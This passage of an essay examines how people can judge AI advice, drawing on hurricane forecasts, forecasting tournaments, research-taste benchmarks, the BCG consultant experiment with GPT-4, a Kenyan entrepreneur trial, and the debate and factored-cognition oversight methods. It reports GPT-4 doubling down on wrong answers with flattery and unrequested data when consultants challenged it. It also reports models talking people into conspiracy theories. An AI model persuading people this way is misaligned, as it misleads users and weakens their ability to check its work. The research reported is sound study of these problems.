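The center and Google DeepMind give different accounts of the forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. The center's director, Michael Brennan, said its intensity forecasts "outperformed every model at nearly every lead time" and gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, according to WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the center predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall. These accounts can both be true, since forecasters may have trusted the AI when the physics models disagreed and then improved on its figures. The published forecast errors do not show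 how they decided.

James Franklin, who used to run a branch of the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models work from subtle patterns in historical records, not from physics. That is some reason to expect them to do poorly when a storm behaves unlike any in those records. But Joaquin's path surprised the forecasters too, so unusual conditions do not necessarily favour people.

Forecasters can also seek more information instead of choosing between models. A review by NOAA, the center's parent agency, describes special reconnaissance flights made because the track of Hurricane Imelda in 2025 was hard to forecast. Track forecasts have been more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues think the extra aircraft data are the reason. Those data also improve the models' forecasts, so comparing forecasters with models does not measure the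 value of the decision to send the aircraft.

### From a forecast to a warning

A forecast that jumps back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Local 10 says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid this, moving its forecast gradually until a change in the models looks like a real trend. In 2023–25, official four- and five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic changed less from one cycle to the next than the simple average did, with similar accuracy.

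For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions shifted much more between forecasts than the official ones did. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, though this is one expert's opinion about one storm. The center prefers stable forecasts, which may explain some of DeepMind's lead, but a program could smooth the AI's forecasts too. Comparing a smoothed version with the official forecast would show whether the center needs a person to keep its forecasts stable.

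Someone also has to decide how large a risk justifies a warning. The center issues warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds on a coast. In 2024, its warnings for Hurricane Helene covered parts of Florida, Alabama and Georgia that did not get those winds. Cangialosi and Martinez say some overwarning is expected, because the warnings allow for uncertainty in the forecast.

Evacuating can be the right decision even if the hurricane misses. Suppose an evacuation costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million of harm if the hurricane struck. Evacuating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 20/400, or 5 percent. Officials who evacuate at exactly 5 percent will make good decisions, even though 19 out of 20 evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. The $400 million figure depends partly on a judgment about how much lives are worth, which can't be settled by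 anyone's track record.

AI can help estimate the probability. Google DeepMind's system produced 50 scenarios for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a 1 percent chance will be missing from all 50 independent scenarios about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), while 1,000 scenarios will include about ten examples of it. Officials could set a threshold, and a program could recommend a warning whenever the probability crossed it. This would divide the work as in Denver, with people responsible for the threshold and AI used to estimate the probability.

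### Which strategic decisions resemble a hurricane forecast

Forecasters answer the same question every six hours and find out within five days how far off they were. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, and it averages about 325 a year. The cone on its maps shows the public how uncertain a forecast is. It consists of circles large enough to have contained two-thirds of the official errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

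Even with all this feedback, forecasters who had seen the 2025 results of DeepMind's model still predicted hurricane tracks less accurately than it did in 2026. They may have been right to stay cautious after one good season, or they may have cared more about consistency. If people struggle to decide how much to trust an AI they can check every day, they will probably find it harder with one they can check only once a decade.

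Companies get similar feedback when they forecast weekly sales or set stock levels. A government considering a halt in AI training could get some too, by having its advisers forecast each month how the best Chinese and American models will score on the same tests. Their record would show whether their adjustments improved an AI's forecasts. It would be much weaker evidence of how well they could advise on the halt itself, because a halt happens once and may change how rival companies and governments behave, whereas publishing a forecast does not change a hurricane's course.

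## Forecasting events and choosing experiments: judgment that became measurable

Government agencies have scored hurricane forecasts for decades, but few people scored predictions about wars, elections and interest rates until researchers began running forecasting tournaments. More recently, AI researchers have found a way to score choices of which experiment to run next. So the kind of benchmark Csaszar wants for business strategy now exists for two tasks that people used to call a matter of judgment. On both tasks, AI has caught up with human experts within about a year.

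### How to score a probability

Many tournaments use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70 percent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If the bank cuts rates, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying 70 percent, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 from saying 90 percent.

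It takes many questions to tell good forecasters apart. If every event has a true chance of 70 percent, someone who always says 70 percent beats someone who always says 60 percent by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. That lead would reach two standard errors after about 340 questions.

### Level with the best humans

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who had exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that in October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable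 from superforecasters.

In May, AI had matched superforecasters on questions that a program generates from databases, such as those about share prices. Looking up a lot of data helps with these questions. The other questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern events without a close precedent. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on these too.

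The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

It is also unclear how much either side was adding to the market price. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current price for each market question, and anyone can copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price and that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest, so they may be level partly because both stay near a price set by other people's trades. AI companies also report trading profits, and one founder told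 Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. The ForecastBench results don't rule out such profits, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots during the same months. In spring 2026, ten Pros and the ten best bots were compared on 99 questions. A typical question in the tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's predictions into a team forecast and compared the two. On a yes-or-no question, the comparison is:

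bots' score against Pros = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. The last column below translates each average into an example in which the Pros gave that outcome a 50 percent probability.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | Bots' probability when Pros say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
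| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, and the 95 percent interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a small real lead. The best individual forecasters are still human, since nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring and four did in summer.

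The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he has since changed his position. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the rankings are public.

### Forecasting together

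People with AI have forecast better than people alone for some time. In the late 2010s, one team in the US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested a system that combined human and machine forecasts on 398 problems. It was more accurate than a group of people without machine forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 people an AI assistant. Assistants based on GPT-4 improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker assistant that offered no forecasts. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as a careful one, so good advice cannot fully explain the improvement.

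These gains were augmentation. Now that AI and the best humans are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts should easily produce synergy. Suppose the bots forecast 80 percent and the Pros forecast 60. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, while a joint forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.50 and the joint forecast scores 0.49. Either way, the joint forecast beats the average of their scores by 0.01, which is the square of half the gap between their forecasts.

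The two sides seem to make different mistakes. In the spring tournament, the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots also did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no questions, although there were only 21 of the first kind and 63 of the second.

Pairing a bot with other bots may be cheaper than pairing it with a Pro. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots eventually lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even if people still improve a forecast slightly, many clients won't think the improvement is worth the price.

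### Who writes the questions

In all these contests, somebody has already framed the questions. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction platforms or fills in templates with data from databases. Neither method selects the questions that would most help someone make a decision.

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured how much the choice of question matters. It interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would change a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how they would revise that forecast after each possible answer. By this measure, the average question from the interviews resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two platforms.

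AI can also write forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafted about 14,000 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts, and kept 1,499 after other AI agents had checked them for clarity and difficulty. An expert examined 100 of these and found three that had to be annulled, mostly because the specified source did not publish the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent for questions on Metaculus, but their interval runs from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so AI may be no better. Expert forecasters accepted about three quarters of another sample and rejected 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting.

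This is good evidence that AI can write clear questions with definite answers. It is much weaker evidence that AI can find the question a government most needs to ask, because people chose the source material and decided what counted as a good question. Researchers could apply the institute's measure of informativeness to questions written by AI, but the score would depend on what superforecasters expect to think later rather than on events.

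Dividing a question into parts is a smaller piece of framing that researchers can test by scoring forecasts against events. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecast smaller questions first, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

Advisers also need forecasts of kinds that AI has a weaker record on, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there still think it is worse than top superforecasters. To find out what a policy would cause, researchers there are using the strategy game *Freeciv*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, which would show that decision's effect directly.

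Both human and AI forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Forecasters have also underestimated AI year after year, which is stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one unlikely event. Predicting how a six-month halt would affect the gap between Chinese and American AI requires a conditional forecast of AI progress.

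### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists use the term research taste for the judgment that guides their choices when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks.

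They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one that they did not use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens, or pieces of text, from a pool ten times that size in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on the selection to predict new text as well as possible. The researcher can try many things, such as filtering out spam or repeating the rarer languages.

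The person or model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and could not use AI to design experiments.

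The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / AI's computing hours

If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and the AI needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would reach the expert's final score after about 17 hours. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes the result.

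The average is a geometric mean, which can hide large differences between tasks. For example, hypothetical multipliers of 0.5, 2 and 12 on three tasks would also average about 2.3, the cube root of their product, even though the 0.5 means the AI needed twice as much computing as the expert on that task. But the comparison also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it compares the average of six AI runs with the best of about three human attempts. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one with a human expert cost $9,123.

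Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have recently improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner.

People were still better at telling whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. A person working with it could have caught some false improvements, though this help may no longer be needed once developers train models to make the same checks.

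None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most combined or adjusted known methods. The human submissions contained no newly invented components either, so the classification is no evidence that the experts were more original under these conditions.

TasteVal does not test whether anyone can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE comes closer. It consists of 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Nobody carried out the research to see which would succeed, so the right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with that answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. An AI that does well on TASTE shares the researchers' preferences, which may or may not lead to better research.

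OpenAI's figures come from real work rather than a benchmark. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Programmers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. People chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder ones as the agents improved, the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the progress.

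### Whether the human share shrinks

These scores may cover only judgments that were always checkable, so they don't necessarily show that people's share of judgment shrinks whenever someone invents a score. An election was always going to have a winner, even when nobody recorded the predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn could score the choice of experiments because they had already fixed the problem and the measure of success, which are matters of framing.

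AI may still improve at work that has no score, even though the sceptic is right about what the benchmarks measure. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the AI knew that a score existed but did not know how it was calculated and could not see its results. Hiding the score cut the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was therefore 8 times as efficient as the older one when the score was visible, and about 9 times when it was hidden.

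If the newer model had improved only at raising a visible score, hiding the score should have removed most of its lead. The intervals are wide, and the experts did not attempt the versions with the score hidden, so they might have handled them better than the AI did. The problem was also still fixed in advance. But the result is some evidence against assuming that people will keep doing work because it has no score.

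It is also hard to predict which kinds of judgment someone will find a way to score. Each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build, and then several experts had to attempt it. Before anyone spent that time and money, a research manager could reasonably have said that choosing experiments was a matter of taste and left it to people.

Even if humans do a smaller share of the work on each forecast or experiment, their total work may not fall. When a forecast costs a few dollars instead of thousands, a government can ask far more questions, and someone has to decide which ones are worth asking. The ninefold difference between the interview questions and the popular ones suggests that choosing questions is valuable work. AI could also do this work, and Bosse and colleagues' system already does part of it.

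## Consultants and business owners using AI advice they could not check

People can eventually score a forecast or an AI research experiment, but they usually have no score for an AI's business advice, so they have to use what they already know to decide whether to act on it. Researchers have studied how consultants, small business owners and investors make that decision.

### A case chosen because GPT-4 got it wrong

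In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), all fairly early in their careers, took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure their ability on their own. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to have no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short training course on using it. Good work could affect a participant's bonus.

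About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, which ranged from proposing ten ideas for a neglected market to writing a press release. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to answers written without AI, 5.7 to those by consultants who had GPT-4, and 5.9 to those by consultants who had GPT-4 and training. The gains were 30 and 34 percent, less than the 40 percent Lakhani quotes in the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most. Like the investors' ratings of AI business plans, these grades do not measure whether the work would have made money.

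The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. BCG and the researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would struggle if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

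| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and most people without it found the right brand. Suppose that GPT-4 only ever pushed people towards a wrong brand. Among those who would have been right by themselves, the share it led astray would be:

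share led astray = 1 − (share right with GPT-4 / share right without it)

This gives about 16 percent for the group with GPT-4 alone and 29 percent for the group that also had training. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the training almost certainly did not help on this case. It covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, and may have led people to trust the tool more.

The ratings in the last row came from graders, including other BCG consultants, who did not know which brand was right. They judged how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was. When consultants chose a wrong brand, the notes they wrote without AI averaged 5.3. GPT-4 raised the rating of a wrong note by 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7, after adjusting for differences between participants. When consultants chose the right brand without AI, their notes averaged 6. A chief executive who judged the notes by how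 well they were argued would therefore have tended to prefer wrong advice written with AI to right advice written without it. Csaszar's proposal to have experts rate AI strategies against human ones would have the same problem, unless the experts worked through each case themselves.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well identify what the interviews revealed. The experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 found hard. The lasting finding is that skilled people did worse on a familiar kind of problem, with the evidence in front of them, when they also had a fluent wrong answer.

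Better models make fewer errors, so a checker has to review more answers to find each one. If a model is wrong in one case in 50 and a thorough check takes half an hour, even a perfect checker will spend 25 hours on average for every error caught. That is too long for routine memos but very little time for a decision on which a company's future depends.

### Challenging the answer in the chat

Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined what happened when consultants working on the clothing case questioned GPT-4. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, which matches the number in the two groups that had GPT-4. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's output during the conversation.

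GPT-4 typically answered a first challenge with more statistics supporting the same recommendation. When a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and gave new assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims about its reliability, logical arguments and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve. Skills4Good's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* reports that the consultants made 132 attempts to check an answer, and that each time GPT-4 defended the answer more strongly instead of correcting it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could lead people to override their own expert judgment.

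Randazzo told Walsh that the human is either persuaded or worn down enough to accept the output, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds. Conversation logs also can't show how many would have accepted the same answer from a less insistent model.

The main experiment suggests that most people who avoided GPT-4's mistake did so without arguing with it. About 159 of the 244 consultants chose the right brand. If only 72 challenged GPT-4 in the chat, at least 87 chose correctly without challenging it. GPT-4 may have given some of them the right brand, but others must have relied on the interview notes or their own analysis.

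About two thirds of the people using GPT-4 in the study were right, so Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, goes too far when she says that the whole practice of keeping a human in the loop is "compromised". The study is better evidence against asking a model to check itself. If GPT-4 had overlooked a detail in the interviews, its defence of its answer probably rested on the same oversight, so its second answer added little information.

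Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model, doubts that the case has a correct answer, and adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against an expert's criticism. The right brand was only the one the case writers considered right, and no real company ever invested in it. But five in six consultants working alone chose the same brand, so the case material did point to it. The comparison with a student is fair, and it is a good reason to ask for a second opinion from someone who did not write the first.

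Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers instead of confident ones, and having a separate AI criticise the output. The separate AI would probably help most if it came from a different company, as with the AI models that reviewed one another's treatment plans.

### Kenyan business owners with the same adviser

In a trial in Kenya reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some small business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4. The owners' own income depended on how well they used its advice. An earlier version of the paper describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs.

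The assistant's average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. The difference seems to have come from which advice the owners chose to carry out, since the two groups did not seem to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they received.

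The same advice could help some owners and hurt others, depending on which suggestions they carry out. In an invented example, an assistant gives every owner the same five suggestions. Two would each raise profits by 8 percent, and the other three would each lower them by 5 percent. Each owner has time to carry out two.

| Suggestions carried out | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| Two good ones | +16% |
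| One good and one bad | +3% |
| Two bad ones | −10% |
| Two picked at random, on average | +0.4% |

In this example, owners who lose 10 percent do worse than they would have by choosing suggestions at random. If something similar happened in Kenya, the weaker owners may have tended to choose bad suggestions. Alternatively, a suggestion that is good for a strong business may be bad for a weak one. Advertising, for instance, might raise profits at a shop whose products people already like but waste money at a shop whose products they don't. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant and not the choice of advice.

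On the shoe task, the weaker consultants gained the most from AI, which looks like the opposite of the Kenyan result. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two other studies in which less skilled people gained the most, one of customer support workers and one of law students, where AI also lowered the grades of the stronger students. One explanation is that the AI's output in these tasks was mostly good enough to use unchanged, so less skilled people had more to gain. The Kenyan owners had to separate good suggestions from bad ones, and owners who are bad at running a business may also be bad at judging advice about it.

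A minister choosing from an AI's list of options for halting AI training is in much the same position as the Kenyan owners. The owners could at least see from their profits that something had gone wrong, even if they didn't know which suggestion had caused it.

### Investors who rarely see what they missed

Venture capitalists invest in young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable, and they may wait many years to learn whether a decision was good. Felin draws on a study of these investors by Bonelli (2025) to argue that AI cannot do strategy. As Felin describes the study in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools favoured companies that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting outcomes that followed historical patterns, but less likely to back the unusual companies that produced rare, very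 large successes.

Those investors might not notice the loss. Suppose each investment costs $1 million and returns $50 million, $3 million or nothing. The chances below are invented.

| | Chance of $3 million | Chance of $50 million | Investments that pay off | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 2% | 22% | $1.60 million |
| With the tool | 35% | 1% | 36% | $1.55 million |

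The tool makes far more investments pay off but slightly lowers the average return. Even without the tool, an investor who backs 20 companies has about a two in three chance of never finding a $50 million success (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Most investors who adopted the tool would therefore see more of their companies succeed and have no sign that they had given anything up.

Nobody could catch this kind of error by examining one recommendation, because each might be sensible. Finding it requires comparing many investments with those of other firms, as Bonelli did. That comparison could mislead if the investors who adopted the tools were already looking for safer companies. The study also concerns tools that learn from past successes, and somebody could build one that searches for unusual companies instead.

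### Showing people the disagreement

Evans objects to polished AI recommendations, drawing on experiments he ran with colleagues (Lai and others, 2025). People who received one credible-sounding recommendation tended to adopt it with little critical thought. They felt confident but were poor at judging whether new information was true.

The researchers then biased the AI either towards or against what the person already believed. People became much better at telling true from false, but their confidence fell. In a third arrangement, two AIs with biases on either side of the person's own argued in front of them. This also improved accuracy, and people felt their confidence better matched what they knew. Evans's essay gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

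Lower confidence can be an improvement. Suppose people who get a single recommendation are right 60 percent of the time and feel 85 percent sure, while people with an opinionated AI are right 75 percent of the time and feel 70 percent sure. The second group's confidence differs from its accuracy by 5 points, compared with 25 for the first. But an AI company that only asked customers how sure they felt would conclude that the single recommendation was the better product.

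Disagreement between AIs also shows people what to check. If two AIs had recommended different brands to the BCG consultants, the consultants would have had a reason to go back to the interview notes. Comparing the AIs' answers would not have helped if both had overlooked the same detail. In more formal versions of this idea, AIs debate under set rules while a person judges.

An opinionated AI is more dangerous when nobody argues the other side. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued for or against it. As the title indicates, the models could talk people into believing the theories. The researchers also asked whether simple changes to the model's design could reduce this without making it worse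 at correcting false beliefs. A summary of the paper reports that instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments was effective.

Such an instruction would probably not have helped the consultants. Nobody had told GPT-4 to mislead them, and a model can use accurate figures and still choose the wrong brand if it leaves out information from the interviews.

Asking AI for more explanation has had mixed results. In the radiology trial, step-by-step reasoning helped doctors reject wrong diagnoses, but in the clothing case, GPT-4's extra reasoning mostly justified its first answer. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan. A consultant could have compared GPT-4's claims with the interviews, but many new figures make that check slower and draw attention back to the spreadsheet.

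### What people who caught errors had

Everyone working on the clothing case had the interview notes, so the people who avoided GPT-4's mistake did not have better information than the others. Some were probably better at using the notes. Consultants who had solved the first case without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, and those with less time at the firm were about 12 points less likely. But these figures combine people with and without GPT-4, so they may show only that some consultants are better at business cases, not that skill gave extra protection against a wrong AI answer.

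In Kenya, too, the people who handled the advice best had already been doing well without it. The most likely answer is that people who caught errors could form their own view of the problem, independent of the AI, and were good enough at the task for that view to be useful. In the clothing case, they also had to make the effort to form one. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 7 to 12 minutes less on the case than those without it, and they may otherwise have spent that time on the interviews.

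None of these studies tested this answer directly. Researchers could do so by having half the consultants choose a brand before they opened GPT-4, and then counting how many changed their minds:

change in share right = share who switched from wrong to right − share who switched from right to wrong

If 84.5 percent chose the right brand at first, at most 15.5 percent could switch to it, while GPT-4's advice could lead any of the others to switch away from it. Committing to an answer first might not prevent that. In the earlier trial with clinicians, those who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

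Ministers deciding whether to halt AI training for six months could also write down their own view before consulting an AI. However, unlike the stronger Kenyan business owners, they would have no record of success at that kind of decision.

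## Reaching a conclusion from parts no one person can check

A minister who cannot tell whether an AI's advice on a six-month halt is right might still be able to check it piece by piece, or have a different person check each piece. How much this helps depends on how errors in the pieces combine.

### How errors combine

Suppose the case for the halt needs ten things to be true. The government has the legal power to order it, companies obey, inspectors detect breaches, training does not move abroad, researchers use the time to make AI safer, and so on. If each is 95 percent likely and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is:

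0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An adviser who is right about each step 95 percent of the time will therefore have a sound argument only 60 percent of the time. For the argument to be sound 90 percent of the time, each step would have to be about 99 percent reliable. If one step failed, the halt might still be a good idea, but this argument would no longer support it.

Errors matter less when the conclusion is an average. Suppose ten analysts each estimate how many months the best Chinese model will trail the best American one, and each is typically off by three months. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 3/√10, or about 0.95 months.

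If one AI model produces all ten estimates, its errors will probably be alike. For n estimates with errors of typical size s and a correlation of r between any two, the typical error of the average is:

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

When r is 0.3, the average of the ten estimates is off by about 1.8 months, and the average of a thousand would still be off by more than 1.6 months.

Shared errors also invalidate the calculation for the ten steps. In the extreme case, the model gets either every step right or every step wrong, so the whole argument holds 95 percent of the time instead of 60. But the 95 percent probably comes from tests on familiar questions. If the model is wrong about how companies would react to a halt, it could be much less reliable on all ten steps. If each step were 80 percent reliable and the steps shared no other errors, all ten would hold only 11 percent of the time. The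 steps might still be consistent with one another, because they would all reflect the same mistake.

Subtracting one forecast from another can magnify an error in either. In the earlier example, a $40 billion halt lowered the chance of a serious accident from 3 percent to 2 percent, so it was worth its price if avoiding the accident was worth more than $4 trillion. If the chance with a halt is really 2.5 percent, that threshold doubles to $8 trillion. A 10 percent error in the cost of the halt changes the threshold by only 10 percent. A minister's staff with little time should therefore check the two forecasts first.

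### Judging an argument one step at a time

Factored cognition means answering a large question by splitting it into small ones that people can answer without knowing the rest. The research group Ought (2020) tested it with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. Another expert added quotes that undermined the claim. People who had not read the review then each judged single steps, such as whether some quotes supported a subclaim. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined the judgments with a formula, as Dawes recommended, accepting a claim only if every step passed.

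The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. The method was 69 percent accurate with the most successful settings for combining the judgments, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and accuracy fell to 59 percent under another plausible setting.

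The rule that every step must pass helps explain why the method rejected so many true claims. The arguments averaged about four steps. If judges pass a valid step 81 percent of the time, a valid four-step argument will pass about 43 percent of the time, close to what Ought found. A valid ten-step argument would pass only 12 percent of the time.

Under looser settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes, and none of them showed the gap. An adviser could make the same mistake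 by arguing for a halt from true facts that do not justify one.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Each AI has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on that step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a long program, and another claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The two AIs trace their disagreement to a library the function uses, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program.

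Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have tested this by comparing debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

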